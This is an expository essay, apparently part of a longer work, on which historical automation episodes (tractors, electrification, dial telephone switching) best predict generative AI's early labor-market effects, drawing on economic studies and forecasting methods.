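# Which past waves of automation best predicted the early effects of generative AI on jobs

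## What it means to test a historical comparison

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. It has come in waves: steam power from the late eighteenth century, electric motors and tractors in the early twentieth, and computers from the 1970s. Each wave ended some kinds of work and started others, and each time people predicted mass unemployment. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson created a national commission on automation, which recommended a guaranteed minimum income to support workers through the disruption it expected. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, point out that the disruption never came and that a substantially larger share of Americans had jobs sixty years later.

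Generative AI is software that has learned patterns from a very large body of text, images or code and produces new text, images or code in response to requests in ordinary language. OpenAI gave the public easy access to such software when it released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers use that month to split their data into before and after.

People forecasting generative AI's effects on jobs have mostly argued from earlier waves of automation. With about four years of data, we can now check which of those waves resembles the start of this one.

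### Reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to use their outcomes as a guide. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) describes how to use one. A publisher predicting a novel's sales has information about the book itself, such as its author, plot and style, and information about how novels of that kind usually sell. The psychologists argued that people rely far too heavily on the first kind of information, even when they have little of it. They recommended an "external approach", in which the forecaster asks how such projects usually turn out before asking what is special about this one.

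Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023) reproduces Daniel Kahneman's account of working in a group that was writing a new school curriculum. He asked a colleague, an expert on curricula, how similar groups had fared. The answer implied a 40 percent chance of failure, and the expert rated Kahneman's group slightly below average. Kahneman admits he ignored this information.

The less accurately anyone can predict an individual case, the more a forecast should rely on the average of similar cases. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. Suppose the editor can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80 percent of the time. Then predictability is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the forecast should drop to 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. If the editor had no skill, the forecast should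 be 4,000. Nobody has predicted the effects of new technologies on work well enough to justify a forecast far from the average of past waves, which is the main reason to consult them.

AI is usually compared with general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, define these by three conditions: many sectors use them, they keep improving, and they make invention more productive in the sectors that adopt them. Steam engines, electric motors and computers qualify. Deming and colleagues think AI probably does too, since most jobs involve some prediction and decision-making, and they infer that its effects will take decades to unfold. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* makes this comparison with data, measuring the change in the mix of American jobs over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release against the change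 after computers and the internet arrived.

Forecasters can disagree about which past technologies to compare with generative AI, or agree on those and still disagree about what they imply. del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, a review of the research, note that earlier computers did routine work that a programmer could write down as rules, whereas generative AI also does thinking work that nobody can reduce to rules. That makes earlier computers a weaker guide to which workers generative AI will affect. *AI and the Economy* (2026) restates the common reading of the historical record, that technology destroys particular jobs while total employment keeps growing. The economic historian Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, stresses that in the early Industrial Revolution output per worker rose while real wages stagnated, and that wages caught up only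 after the middle of the nineteenth century. Both readings are accurate, but they cover different stretches of time, and a claim about the long run has little bearing on the first four years.

The forecaster must also decide how broad a class of past cases to use. Kahneman and Tversky's publisher could compare a new book with others by the same author, with others on the same topic, or with hardcover novels in general. The broadest group has the most cases, but they are the least similar to the new book. For AI, the narrow choice is a single occupation that machines took over, such as telephone operating, and the broad one is every general-purpose technology since steam. Either way, the forecaster has only a handful of cases, while a publisher has thousands. Kahneman and Tversky considered some questions essentially unique, such as when an effective cure for leukemia would be found, and a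 reader could fairly say the same of AI. They suggested a partial remedy, which is to compare a different quantity. For example, percentage cost overruns are easier to compare across industries than development costs. Similarly, the number of jobs lost to tractors is little help in predicting the effects of chatbots, but we can compare the speed at which an occupation's share of employment shrank with the speed today.

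### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation treat an occupation as a bundle of tasks and ask whether a person or a machine does each task more cheaply. In an invented example, ten clerks in an insurance office answer customers' letters. Each letter takes 30 minutes: 6 to read the file, 18 to write the reply and 6 to telephone the customer. A clerk working 40 hours a week answers 80 letters, so the office answers 800.

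Suppose the office buys a tool that suggests phrases as the clerk writes. Writing then takes 12 minutes and the whole answer takes 24. The tool helps the clerk, who still performs every task. Now suppose the office instead buys software that writes the entire reply, which the clerk checks in 3 minutes. An answer then takes 15 minutes of the clerk's time. The software has automated the writing task, but the clerk's occupation still exists.

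In the model in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026), an employer decides whether to switch by comparing the wage cost of doing the task by hand with the price of computing plus the wages spent on review and correction. At $20 an hour, a letter that takes 18 minutes to write costs the office $6. If a machine draft costs 50 cents to generate and $1 to check, the office saves $4.50 a letter. If each draft needed 18 minutes of repair, writing the letter by hand would be cheaper.

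Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the transfer of tasks from people to machines the displacement effect. For the same 800 letters, the office with the letter-writing software needs 5 clerks instead of 10. The tool that only helps lowers the number to 8, so it doesn't guarantee anyone's job either. Whether the clerks keep their jobs depends on how many letters customers want once letters are cheaper. To keep all ten busy, the office would have to send 1,000 letters a week with the helping tool and 1,600 with the software. Economists measure this response with demand elasticity, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If the price of a letter fell in step with the clerks' time, the elasticity would have to be at least one to keep all ten clerks at work.

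Acemoglu and Restrepo also describe an opposing "reinstatement effect," in which new tasks appear that people do better than machines. The insurance office might spend its savings on a service that advises customers before they file a claim, and hire three advisers. Those are reinstated jobs, but the former clerks may not get them. Reinstatement also doesn't always keep pace with displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slow growth of employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, together with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. Drawing on their work, Deming and colleagues warn that workers fare worst when a machine replaces them but barely raises output, as with automated supermarket checkouts.

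Automation affects pay differently from headcount. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that the effect on pay depends largely on which tasks the machine takes over. If software does a clerk's writing, which took training, more people can do the job and its pay may fall. If it does the filing and leaves the difficult telephone calls, fewer people qualify and pay may rise.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, looked for this contrast across eight decades of American data. They compared the text of every US utility patent issued from 1920 to 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed, such as an automatic mail-processing machine for mail handlers. They counted it as augmentation if it resembled what an occupation produced, such as a method for strengthening fingernails for nail technicians. Employment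 grew in occupations exposed to augmentation and shrank in those exposed to automation. The same occupations tended to be exposed to both, which is a reason for caution with exposure scores, estimates of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. A high score for the insurance clerks would be equally consistent with the helping tool and the letter-writing software.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues observe that standard versions of the task approach compare the economy before a change with the economy after it has settled, and assume that displaced workers find other work. This is a weakness here because, four years into a change, most of what anyone can observe is the adjustment between those two points.

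### Seven test questions

Total employment alone cannot yet distinguish one historical comparison from another. Esposito and Zhang simulate a 50 percent gain in AI's computing efficiency. If the gain arrives all at once, paid hours fall by 4.6 percent. If it is spread over about seven years, hours never fall more than about a quarter of one percent below their normal path. A dip that small would not be visible in payroll statistics, so slow change and no change would look the same in the totals. Other assumptions would change these figures, but the difficulty is general. The comparison therefore uses seven questions on which past episodes differ.

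1. How fast does the mix of occupations change? Deming and colleagues measure this with occupational churn. They take each occupation group's share of employment at two dates and add up the absolute changes. Sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of US employment between 2012 and 2022 and business occupations rose from 4.4 to 5.8, so these groups add 1.7 and 1.4 points. A shift between groups counts twice, once as a loss and once as a gain, and a shift inside a group does not count at all. The Brookings researchers concede that economy-wide measures would miss a small fire on the stove, though they would catch a burning house.

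2. Does total employment fall? Recessions, interest rates and immigration move the total as well, and the years since 2022 include the recovery from the pandemic. Payroll counts also leave out people who work for themselves, among them founders who have yet to hire anyone.

3. Do firms adjust by hiring less or by dismissing people? An office that needs five clerks can lay off the other five, or wait for them to leave and not replace them. Unemployment figures pick up layoffs much sooner than they pick up vacancies that never opened. Esposito and Zhang mention shorter hours and changed duties as further outlets, and a headcount records neither.

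4. Which age groups lose? The useful distinction is between entrants, people starting out in an occupation, and incumbents, people already in it when the technology arrives. A hiring freeze spares incumbents and falls on entrants, who may never learn that the job they would have had is gone.

5. Which skill and pay levels lose? Past waves differ a good deal here. Deming and colleagues describe a long period in which American employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrank in the middle, which economists call job polarization, and a more recent one in which growth has concentrated at the top.

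6. Do jobs or wages move? Workers can keep an occupation alive by accepting less. Kishtainy recalls the hand-loom weavers of mid-nineteenth-century Manchester, many of whom went on weaving through 18-hour days as their earnings collapsed. A count of weavers would have understated the damage badly.

7. Where does new work appear? Autor and colleagues track it through the index of job titles that US census clerks use to classify people's answers, which gained "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. They estimate that most current employment is in specialties that emerged after 1940. Between 1940 and 1980 much of the new work was in middle-paid production and clerical jobs. Since then it has appeared mainly in high-paid professions, and secondarily in low-paid services.

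The last of these questions, whether a technology creates new work, is the hardest to answer early. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and as aeroplane inventors in 1910, but "Airplane Designer" did not enter the census index of occupations until 1950. Esposito and Zhang argue that official statistics record losses in established jobs promptly and new activities late, and so overstate displacement for years. If they are right, a finding in 2026 that AI has created little new work is weak evidence either way.

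### Two rules

A fair comparison has to look at each technology at the same point in its spread through the economy. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam brought its productivity gains only after 1830, because the industries that adopted it early were a small part of the British economy. Four years after the first steam-powered mills, an observer would have found almost no effect in national figures. Comparing AI's first four years with the full history of steam or the tractor makes AI's effects look small because AI has had less time to spread.

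Deciding which stages of two technologies to compare takes judgment. Esposito and Zhang identify a breakthrough and a first usable product for each technology and, for computers and AI, a mass standard that most people came to know. For electricity, the breakthrough is Edison's lamp and first power station (1879 to 1882), and the first usable product is the Niagara transmission line (1896). For computers, the breakthrough is the microprocessor (1971), the first usable products are the first mass-market personal computers (1977), and the mass standard is the IBM PC (1981). For AI, the breakthrough is AlexNet, an image-recognition program (2012), the first usable product is OpenAI's text-writing model GPT-2 (February 2019), and the mass standard is ChatGPT. Counting from the first usable product, AI in late 2026 is nearly eight years old, the age personal computers reached in about 1985. Counting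 from the mass standard also gives 1985.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because GPT-2 was a research model that hardly anyone used at work. If ChatGPT was the first usable product, the matching year for computers is 1981, three years before the Census Bureau began asking employed adults whether they used a computer at work. A forecaster can therefore make AI look somewhat faster or slower by choosing a different starting date.

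The other rule is to admit hindsight. Nobody wrote down in 2021 what the history of telephone switchboards implied for chatbots. Anyone who draws that lesson in 2026 already knows what the payroll studies found and can easily pick matching details out of a long history. Kahneman and Tversky warned that hindsight leads experts to overestimate how predictable outcomes were. Hindsight also affects the choice of questions. Age would probably not have its own question if researchers had not already reported early job losses among workers in their early twenties. A close match between an old episode and the present data is therefore weaker evidence than a successful forecast.

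Taking each episode's lesson only from research on that episode, and noting which predictions were made early, gives some protection against hindsight. Deming and colleagues published their predictions in 2024, when they thought it was still too early to see any direct effect of ChatGPT on the labor market. They predicted rising investment with slow productivity growth at first, and large but steady declines in the employment share of AI-exposed jobs, especially in sectors where demand grows little as incomes rise. They also expected routine office and retail sales jobs to keep shrinking. About half of the data relevant to these predictions arrived after they were published, so a match with them counts for more than a match with a lesson first written down in 2026.

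## Farm machinery and electric power: the long historical record

American farming took about ninety years to shrink from two fifths of all jobs to a few percent, and electric motors took about forty to replace steam engines in the country's factories. Forecasters who expect AI to cause gradual changes in work rely on both episodes. But some counties and plants changed faster than the national average, and those local changes are often a better guide to a technology's first few years.

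### Ninety years of shrinking farm employment

In 1880 more than 40 percent of American workers were farmers or farm laborers, according to the census series that Deming and colleagues assembled. The share fell by about 4 percentage points a decade, to near 3 percent by 1970. The decline was so steady that no single machine's effect stands out. Inventors had built steam engines for farm work by the early nineteenth century, but until the 1860s farmers threshed wheat and oats with hand flails or horses. Steam made threshing more than a hundred times as productive, but farmers took another half-century to adopt it widely. Tractors with internal combustion engines, which completed the change, spread in the late 1910s and early 1920s.

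The number of farmers can rise while farming's share of jobs falls. Boone and Wilse-Samson's *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration* dates the peak of the American farm population to about 1916, thirty-six years after the employment series begins. In 1900, the farm population was still growing even though farming's share of employment was in long-term decline.

Tractors came late to American farms and spread unevenly. Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, cites an estimate of 3,000 tractors in the country in 1910, about one per county. Henry Ford's Fordson, the first mass-produced model, appeared in 1917, and by 1930 farms had about a million tractors. Only 16.8 percent of farms owned one that year, and 32.4 percent did in 1940.

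The design of early tractors caused part of the delay. The Fordson sat low and its wheels were a fixed distance apart, so a farmer could not drive it over growing corn or cotton. It could do 77 percent of the tasks in growing small grains such as wheat, but only 38 percent of those for crops planted in rows. International Harvester's Farmall, introduced in 1924, was the first tractor that could also cultivate row crops, and it spread widely in the 1930s.

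Tractors directly saved less labor than their reputation suggests. Eisner quotes a Department of Agriculture estimate from *Reshaping the Landscape*, Olmstead and Rhode's history of the tractor's spread. By 1944 tractors saved about 1.7 billion hours of work a year compared with 1917 to 1921, including 760 million hours that farmers had spent looking after horses and mules. The total was about 8 percent of the labor that farming required, or 850,000 workers. If farming's share of jobs fell in a straight line, it was about 15 percent by 1944, so the saving equaled little more than one percentage point of national employment. Farming's share had fallen by roughly ten points since 1917. Tractors also made later machines possible, so the estimate leaves out some of their influence, but most of the decline in that period must have had other causes.

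### Why more food meant fewer farmers

Farm jobs, like the insurance clerks' jobs in the previous section, depended on how much more customers would buy, and people can eat only so much. If new equipment doubles what each of 100 farmers grows, and families buy 10 percent more food because it is cheaper, 55 farmers can meet the demand.

Boone and Wilse-Samson cite two economists of the 1930s, Altschul and Strauss, who blamed the long farm slump of the 1920s and 1930s on this combination of fast-growing production and demand that responded little to price. Mechanization also added to the food supply because cars and tractors, unlike horses and mules, needed no feed, which freed about 10 percent of the country's cropland and pasture for other uses. Foreign demand during the First World War hid the problem for a few years by raising crop prices, and farmers borrowed heavily to buy land. Prices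 collapsed after the war, and many lost their farms to lenders.

Demand does not always level off as it did for food. *To predict the future of work with AI, study the past*, an essay in economist David Deming's newsletter Forked Lightning, contrasts farming with health care. American life expectancy at birth rose from 49 to 79 years between 1900 and 2019, yet Americans still wanted more medical care. Health spending grew from 5 percent of national income in 1960 to more than 17 percent. Farming is therefore a good guide only to occupations whose customers soon have enough of what they provide.

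### Who left the land

Deming and colleagues also give the decline in proportional terms, about 20 percent a decade. If people work for about forty years, roughly a quarter of any workforce retires each decade. Farming's share could therefore have shrunk that fast without any farmer quitting before retirement, provided that few young people replaced those who retired.

Census records partly fit that account. Eisner linked men's records from one census to the next by name, birth year and birthplace. Among people living on farms in 1910, those under 20 were less likely than their elders to be on a farm in 1930. But the data include people in counties with hardly any tractors, so this pattern cannot isolate the effect of the machines.

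To isolate the effect of tractors, Eisner compared counties in ten Midwestern states. Prosperous, well-run farms probably bought tractors first, so a simple comparison would mislead. Eisner therefore used the crops each county grew in 1910, before tractors were common, to predict where tractors spread. Early tractors suited wheat and hay much better than corn, and this prediction doesn't depend on how well anyone ran a farm. Economists call such a predictor an instrument.

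The results reverse the general pattern. Where tractors spread, men who already worked in agriculture in 1910 were less likely to have a job in 1930 and more likely to have left the labor force. Boys under 18 who lived on farms there in 1910 were more likely to be farming in both 1930 and 1940, and by 1940 they were less likely to have left their home county. They also had less schooling. Their 1940 wages were lower and their income from other sources was higher, as one would expect of people who ran farms. By 1940 the older workers' losses had shrunk but not disappeared.

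Eisner's own checks give reason for caution. The same comparison for 1900 to 1910, before tractors could have mattered, found sizable differences in employment, so the counties were already on different paths. The estimates from separate crops also failed a statistical test of consistency in most versions. An earlier draft, Eisner (2019), reported that for every farm resident exposed to tractors, 0.4 had moved off the farm by 1930 and 0.5 by 1940, while manufacturing gained 0.2 jobs. The two accounts could both be true, since a farm population can shrink while the sons who remain do well, but the later version found little sign of migration.

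Steep, uneven ground hindered tractors and the larger equipment they pulled, so French (2022), in *Essays in Labor Economics*, measured how much elevation varied every ten meters and used it to predict how much farmers invested in machinery between 1910 and 1920. Records from farms in 35 counties show that the hours of machine work needed for the five main crop tasks fell from 8.7 in 1909 to 7.5 in 1919 and that progress slowed afterwards, which suggests why that decade mattered.

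French compared counties one standard deviation apart in investment, roughly the gap between an average county and one that invested more than five sixths of the others. Hired farm workers in the higher-investment county were 10 percentage points more likely to have left agriculture by 1920, but farm owners and their families were no more likely to leave. The hired workers who left farming mostly stayed in the same county and entered lower-paid occupations than people who left it usually did. Farmers' sons from high-investment counties earned more in 1940 than their peers elsewhere, and the sons of laborers who had left farming earned less.

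Ownership would explain both sets of findings, because a farmer's son could expect to take over land that the tractor had made more productive, and a hired man could not. In French's model of the whole economy, the new machinery left 16 percent of workers worse off over their lifetimes, and their losses added up to 11 percent of everyone's gains.

French's design passes two checks. Rugged counties were no less productive than smooth ones in 1900, and French finds no effect on people who worked outside farming. Neither check rules out a shock that hit only flat, grain-growing counties, such as the wartime boom in crop prices. But that boom should have kept workers on farms, so it would more likely lead French to underestimate displacement than to overestimate it. The finding about lower-paid jobs is weaker because it covers only people who left, who may have differed from those who stayed,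 although French found no difference in literacy between the two groups.

### Machines, wages and the Depression

Economists have argued for decades about whether machines pushed people off the land or better wages pulled them away. The mechanical cotton picker is the most closely studied case. Heinicke and Grove, in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*, trace its spread between 1949 and 1964 and note that most of the South's rural labor force was gone by 1970. Peterson and Kislev (1986) modeled the labor market for cotton pickers and attributed 79 percent of the fall in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 percent to cheaper machine harvesting. *Better opportunities or worse?*, a 2003 study of the disappearance of cotton harvest labor in 12 states, challenged that conclusion. It used newly reconstructed data and found that machines and government farm programs played important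 roles.

Fligstein, in *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites*, describes how a New Deal program cut cotton acreage and gave large landowners the capital to buy tractors. The owners then farmed bigger tracts with machines and wage labor, displacing Black and white tenants. A study that attributed all of that displacement to tractors would also be counting the effects of the subsidy.

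Migration also influenced which machines farmers bought. *More Hands, More Power?* (Lafortune, Tessada and González-Velosa, 2013) found that where immigration increased the labor supply, farms became smaller and shifted away from capital-intensive crops. By contrast, Eisner cites research showing that landowners bought more tractors after the great Mississippi flood drove African Americans out of the Delta. In a county with many tractors and few farmhands, the farmhands may therefore have left before the tractors arrived.

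Farm prices fell sharply after the Depression began in 1929, yet the farm population rose by 2 million between 1930 and 1933, because people who had lost work in towns moved back to the land and fewer farm families left it. Boone and Wilse-Samson found that most of these people went to farms with few machines, where they could at least grow food. Mechanized counties meanwhile lost farm jobs and residents, and many of those leaving went to poorer farms. Smooth land, which suited machines, predicted this out-migration only during the Depression. In ordinary years, displaced farmhands could find other work close to home, which fits French's finding that people who left farming in the 1910s rarely left the county. How much a machine hurts the workers it replaces therefore depends partly on the job market at the time.

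### The seven questions in the tractor's first years

The Fordson of 1917 is the closest match to a mass product, so these answers describe the late 1910s and the 1920s.

1. *How fast did the mix of occupations change?* Slowly. Four points a decade is about 1.6 points in four years, and farming had been shrinking at that rate since long before 1917.
2. *Did total employment fall?* There is no sign that tractors lowered it. Other industries absorbed many of the workers whom farms no longer needed until the Depression began.
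3. *Did employers hire less or dismiss people?* Most farms relied on family labor, so much of the adjustment came from children who chose other work. Hired hands left mechanizing farms, but census records cannot separate those whom farmers dismissed from those who quit.
4. *Which age groups lost?* Young people left farming most often, but Eisner's estimates suggest that tractors themselves hurt older workers more.
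5. *Which skill and pay levels lost?* Hired laborers lost and owners gained.
6. *Did jobs or wages move?* Both did. Hired workers lost farm jobs and moved into lower-paid occupations. Annual wage records for individuals do not exist for those years, so French had to rank occupations by what they paid in 1940.
7. *Where did new work appear?* Mostly off the farm, especially in factories. Farming itself gained new tasks, such as running and repairing machinery, which young people seem to have learned more readily.

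### The dynamo and the old factory

The standard argument for patience with new technologies comes from the economic historian Paul David, who studied the dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current. Manufacturers were running machinery on electric motors soon after Edison's first power station opened. Forked Lightning reports David's figures for 1899, when only 3 percent of American homes had electric lighting and electricity supplied about 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. The factory share did not pass one half until the early 1920s. Wide use came about 40 years after Edison's light bulb and 90 years after Michael Faraday discovered the underlying principle. Devine (1983) gives a similar chronology, in which steam engines provided about 80 percent of mechanical power in factories around 1900 and electric motors provided about 78 percent by 1929, some 45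 years after the first factory installed one.

David's explanation starts with the layout of a steam-powered factory. BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* describes how a single large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building. Belts connected the shaft to each machine, so machines had to stand where the belts could reach. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor kept the shaft, belts and floor plan, and gained little. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials moved in one direction, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

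Damron (2025), in *Gains from factory electrification*, cites two estimates that explain why factory layout mattered more than the price of power. Energy made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even free electricity could barely have lowered them. Moving materials around the plant took more than 20 percent of the average factory's wage bill. To reduce that expense, an owner needed a redesigned plant, often a new building, and managers who knew how to lay it out. Owners had little reason to scrap a working steam plant early.

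Growth accounting supports the view that electricity took a long time to raise productivity. Damron reports estimates that electrification produced between a quarter and a half of the growth in American manufacturing productivity from 1919 to 1929. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, finds that electricity, like steam, raised productivity a great deal but only after a substantial lag.

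### Early gains where power was cheap

Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020), in *Powering Up Productivity*, dispute the explanation for the delay. They followed 156 manufacturing industries across the most urban American counties from 1890 to 1940. Electricity was worth more to industries that used a lot of power, and it was cheaper near hydroelectric plants because early lines could not carry current far at a reasonable cost. The economists therefore compared heavy power users with other industries in the same county, and tested whether the gap between them grew faster in counties within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant.

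Productivity rose quickly near power plants. By 1900, output per worker there had grown 4 percent more in a power-intensive industry than in a less power-intensive one. The difference reached about 11 percent by 1920 and stayed there until 1940. When the economists compared industries nationwide, ignoring location, the benefits appeared only in 1930, which reproduces David's long lag. They concluded that the main obstacle was the price and supply of electricity, since manufacturers who could get cheap power reorganized within a decade.

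Damron's records from North Carolina factories support both views. Factories within 30 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to electrify, which supports the emphasis on access. Corporations were also more likely to electrify than partnerships or single owners, presumably because they could raise money more easily. Cotton mills that ran entirely on electricity were considerably more productive than mills that combined it with steam or water power, which fits David's argument about old equipment.

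Much of the case for expecting slow effects from AI depends on why electricity took forty years to have its effects. If the cause was that power lines had not reached many firms, the delay has little bearing on AI, since anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot. If the cause was that firms had to redesign their work, the delay is a much better guide, because installing a chatbot does not reorganize an office. The hydroelectric comparison suggests that the redesign can happen within ten years, at least for firms with a strong reason to do it.

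### What electrification did to jobs and pay

Damron's evidence on workers comes from annual state reports on individual factories between 1905 and 1926. Such data are rare because the federal records of individual plants from those years no longer exist. The reports cover 714 cotton mills, of which 5 percent used electricity in 1905 and 83 percent in 1926. To avoid mistaking the effects of better management for those of electricity, Damron compared the change in each mill after it electrified with the change in mills that had not. Output per worker rose by about 10 percent. The number of employees did not change significantly, though each worker tended more spindles. Pay rose by about 4.5 percent for the best-paid men and 3.5 percent for the best-paid women, and did not change for the lowest-paid of either sex.

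In other industries, electrified factories paid average wages about 16 percent higher than factories without electricity but produced over 30 percent more per worker, so workers received a smaller share of the value of output. Part of these differences reflects which factories chose to electrify. When Damron followed 1,140 of these factories from 1915 to 1920, the differences in wages and productivity shrank, and the fall in workers' share was no longer statistically significant.

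Fiszbein and colleagues, by contrast, found that in the industries and places that gained most from cheap electricity, craftsmen made up a smaller share of the workforce and low-skilled production workers a larger one. An 1899 patent application described a glassmaking machine that would "dispense with a number of skilled workmen". The share of professional and technical workers rose only after 1930. These findings are compatible with Damron's, because a mill can pay its best workers more while the industry as a whole employs fewer craftsmen, but they make it hard to say that electricity simply favored skill. Studies using other data also disagree. Damron cites one in which electricity was associated with better-educated workers and another in which it raised demand for clerks and manual workers but lowered it for skilled blue-collar workers.

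Whether employment grew depended on the market. Fiszbein and colleagues found that electricity on average created more factory jobs than it destroyed, although the new jobs paid less. Where firms had been small in 1890, both output and employment grew. Where firms had been large, output per worker rose quickly but employment grew little, and craftsmen lost ground mainly in those places. The economists argue that large firms' customers responded less to price, so the firms kept more of the savings as profit instead of cutting prices and selling more. The mechanism is the same as in farming, except that the weak response came partly from sellers' market power. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the economists had no data on prices or profit margins and used firm size as a substitute.

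Both studies measure relative effects, which limits their use in forecasting. If electrified mills took customers from older ones, the industry could lose jobs even if no electrified mill cut any. Fiszbein and colleagues' method removes whatever affected an entire industry or county, including war orders and the Depression, but it also removes any effect of electricity that was the same everywhere. Damron looked for an instrument like those in the tractor studies but did not find one reliable enough for the main results.

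The farming and electricity cases partly overlap. Damron cites research showing that electrification drew workers out of agriculture, and Deming and colleagues note that the same technologies that mechanized farms raised productivity in factories. Mass migration from Europe and the spread of schooling also changed the workforce in the same years. Counting tractors and electric motors as two independent examples of slow change somewhat overstates the evidence.

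### The seven questions in electricity's first years

In 1900, four years after the Niagara transmission line opened in 1896, electricity supplied about 5 percent of factory power. Most of the evidence on how it affected workers comes from the following two decades.

1. *How fast did the mix of occupations change?* Nationally, hardly at all. Blue-collar jobs stayed at about 40 percent of employment from 1880 to 1960. Within ten years, though, production workers were replacing craftsmen in places with cheap power.
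2. *Did total employment fall?* No fall is visible. Cotton mills kept about as many workers as before, and factory employment grew where firms were small. Fiszbein and colleagues cite the cement industry as an exception, with large job losses.
3. *Did employers hire less or dismiss people?* The surviving records count workers without tracking who arrived and who left. Since headcounts in North Carolina's mills barely moved, there was little net loss to explain.
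4. *Which age groups lost?* There is little evidence. The share of children in the mills did not change consistently, and the share of apprentices in electrified industries fell significantly only by 1940.
5. *Which skill and pay levels lost?* Craftsmen in the middle lost ground, especially in industries with large firms. The best-paid mill workers gained.
6. *Did jobs or wages move?* In the mills, pay at the top rose and headcount did not change significantly. Output grew faster than wages.
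7. *Where did new work appear?* Inside the factories. Electrified industries employed a wider range of occupations from 1910 onward, and most of the added jobs were low-skilled production work. Growth in technical jobs came decades later.

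## Telephone switchboards and industrial robots: what happened to new and existing workers

The records on tractors and electric motors mostly describe counties and factories, so they give only a rough picture of what happened to people whose work a machine took over. Two narrower episodes give a clearer one. American telephone companies automated the main task of a single occupation on a known date in each city, and German social security records follow factory workers for twenty years as robots arrived. Dial telephones did the most lasting harm to women who were already operators, while robots in Germany mainly kept newcomers out of factory jobs. The difference matters for AI because payroll studies since 2022 have reported losses among workers aged 22 to 25.

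### How AT&T replaced its operators

In the early twentieth century, a telephone operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard at the local exchange. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, was the country's largest employer by the early 1920s, and operators made up about half its workforce. Most were young, white, American-born women. The job paid better than factory work, but turnover reached 40 percent a year, so many women held it at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation* that about 14 percent of white American-born women born around 1900 did.

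Manual switching became harder as the network grew. A hundred subscribers can form 4,950 pairs, and ten thousand can form about 50 million. Inventors had built an automatic system by the early 1890s, in which each turn of a dial on the caller's telephone moved switches at the exchange. AT&T's engineers did not recommend it for large cities until 1917. About 32 percent of the company's telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, and the last manual exchange closed in 1978. In a separate study quoted by Conversable Economist, the two economists attribute this delay to how much of AT&T's business, from pricing to billing, depended on manual switching. The company had to change those operations too, much as factory owners had to rearrange their plants around electric motors.

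Within a city, though, the change was abrupt. Preparation took two or three years, but engineers needed only a few minutes to disconnect the manual switchboards and connect the machines. Operators still handled long-distance calls and inquiries, but AT&T expected to need up to 70 or 80 percent fewer operators in large cities.

### Comparing cities that switched at different times

AT&T's regional companies chose when to switch to dial service, and similar cities sometimes switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, got it in 1939. Researchers can therefore use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose, hypothetically, that operators fell from 4 to 2 percent of young working women in Lawrence during the 1920s and from 4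 to 3.8 percent in Lowell. Subtracting Lowell's drop of 0.2 percentage points from Lawrence's drop of 2 gives an estimated effect of 1.8 points.

No complete list existed of the dates when cities switched to dial service. Feigenbaum and Gross found a 1937 company document that covered 164 of the larger cities. For the rest, their assistants searched more than 26,000 newspaper pages, since local papers announced when dialing would start. The main comparison covers 2,845 cities with at most 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 switched before the 1940 census. AT&T usually converted cities of this size all at once.

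The method would mislead if the cities that switched were already on a different path. Larger cities tended to switch earlier, so the economists adjusted for population. With that adjustment, trends in young women's employment, marriage and school attendance were similar in both groups of cities before the switch.

### Women who came of age after the switch

After a city automated its telephone switchboards, the number of young white American-born women working as operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80 percent. The decline removed about 2 percent of the jobs that women aged 16 to 25 held in the city. Because turnover was high, it may have closed off a first job to 10 to 15 percent of the women in the largest cohorts.

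Young women's employment rate did not measurably fall. The estimate is a rise of 0.04 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way. The lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 points, so this estimate alone can't rule out that every lost job left one more young woman without work. Growth in other occupations is better evidence that they found other jobs. Among young women with jobs, the share working as operators fell by 1.52 points, while restaurant work gained 0.83 points, typing and secretarial work 0.54 and beauty parlors 0.12, which together nearly match the loss. If these women had spread across occupations in the existing proportions, restaurants would have gained only 0.06 points and secretarial work 0.18. The youngest women went mainly into restaurants, which paid less. Those aged 21 to 25 were more likely to find office work at similar pay.

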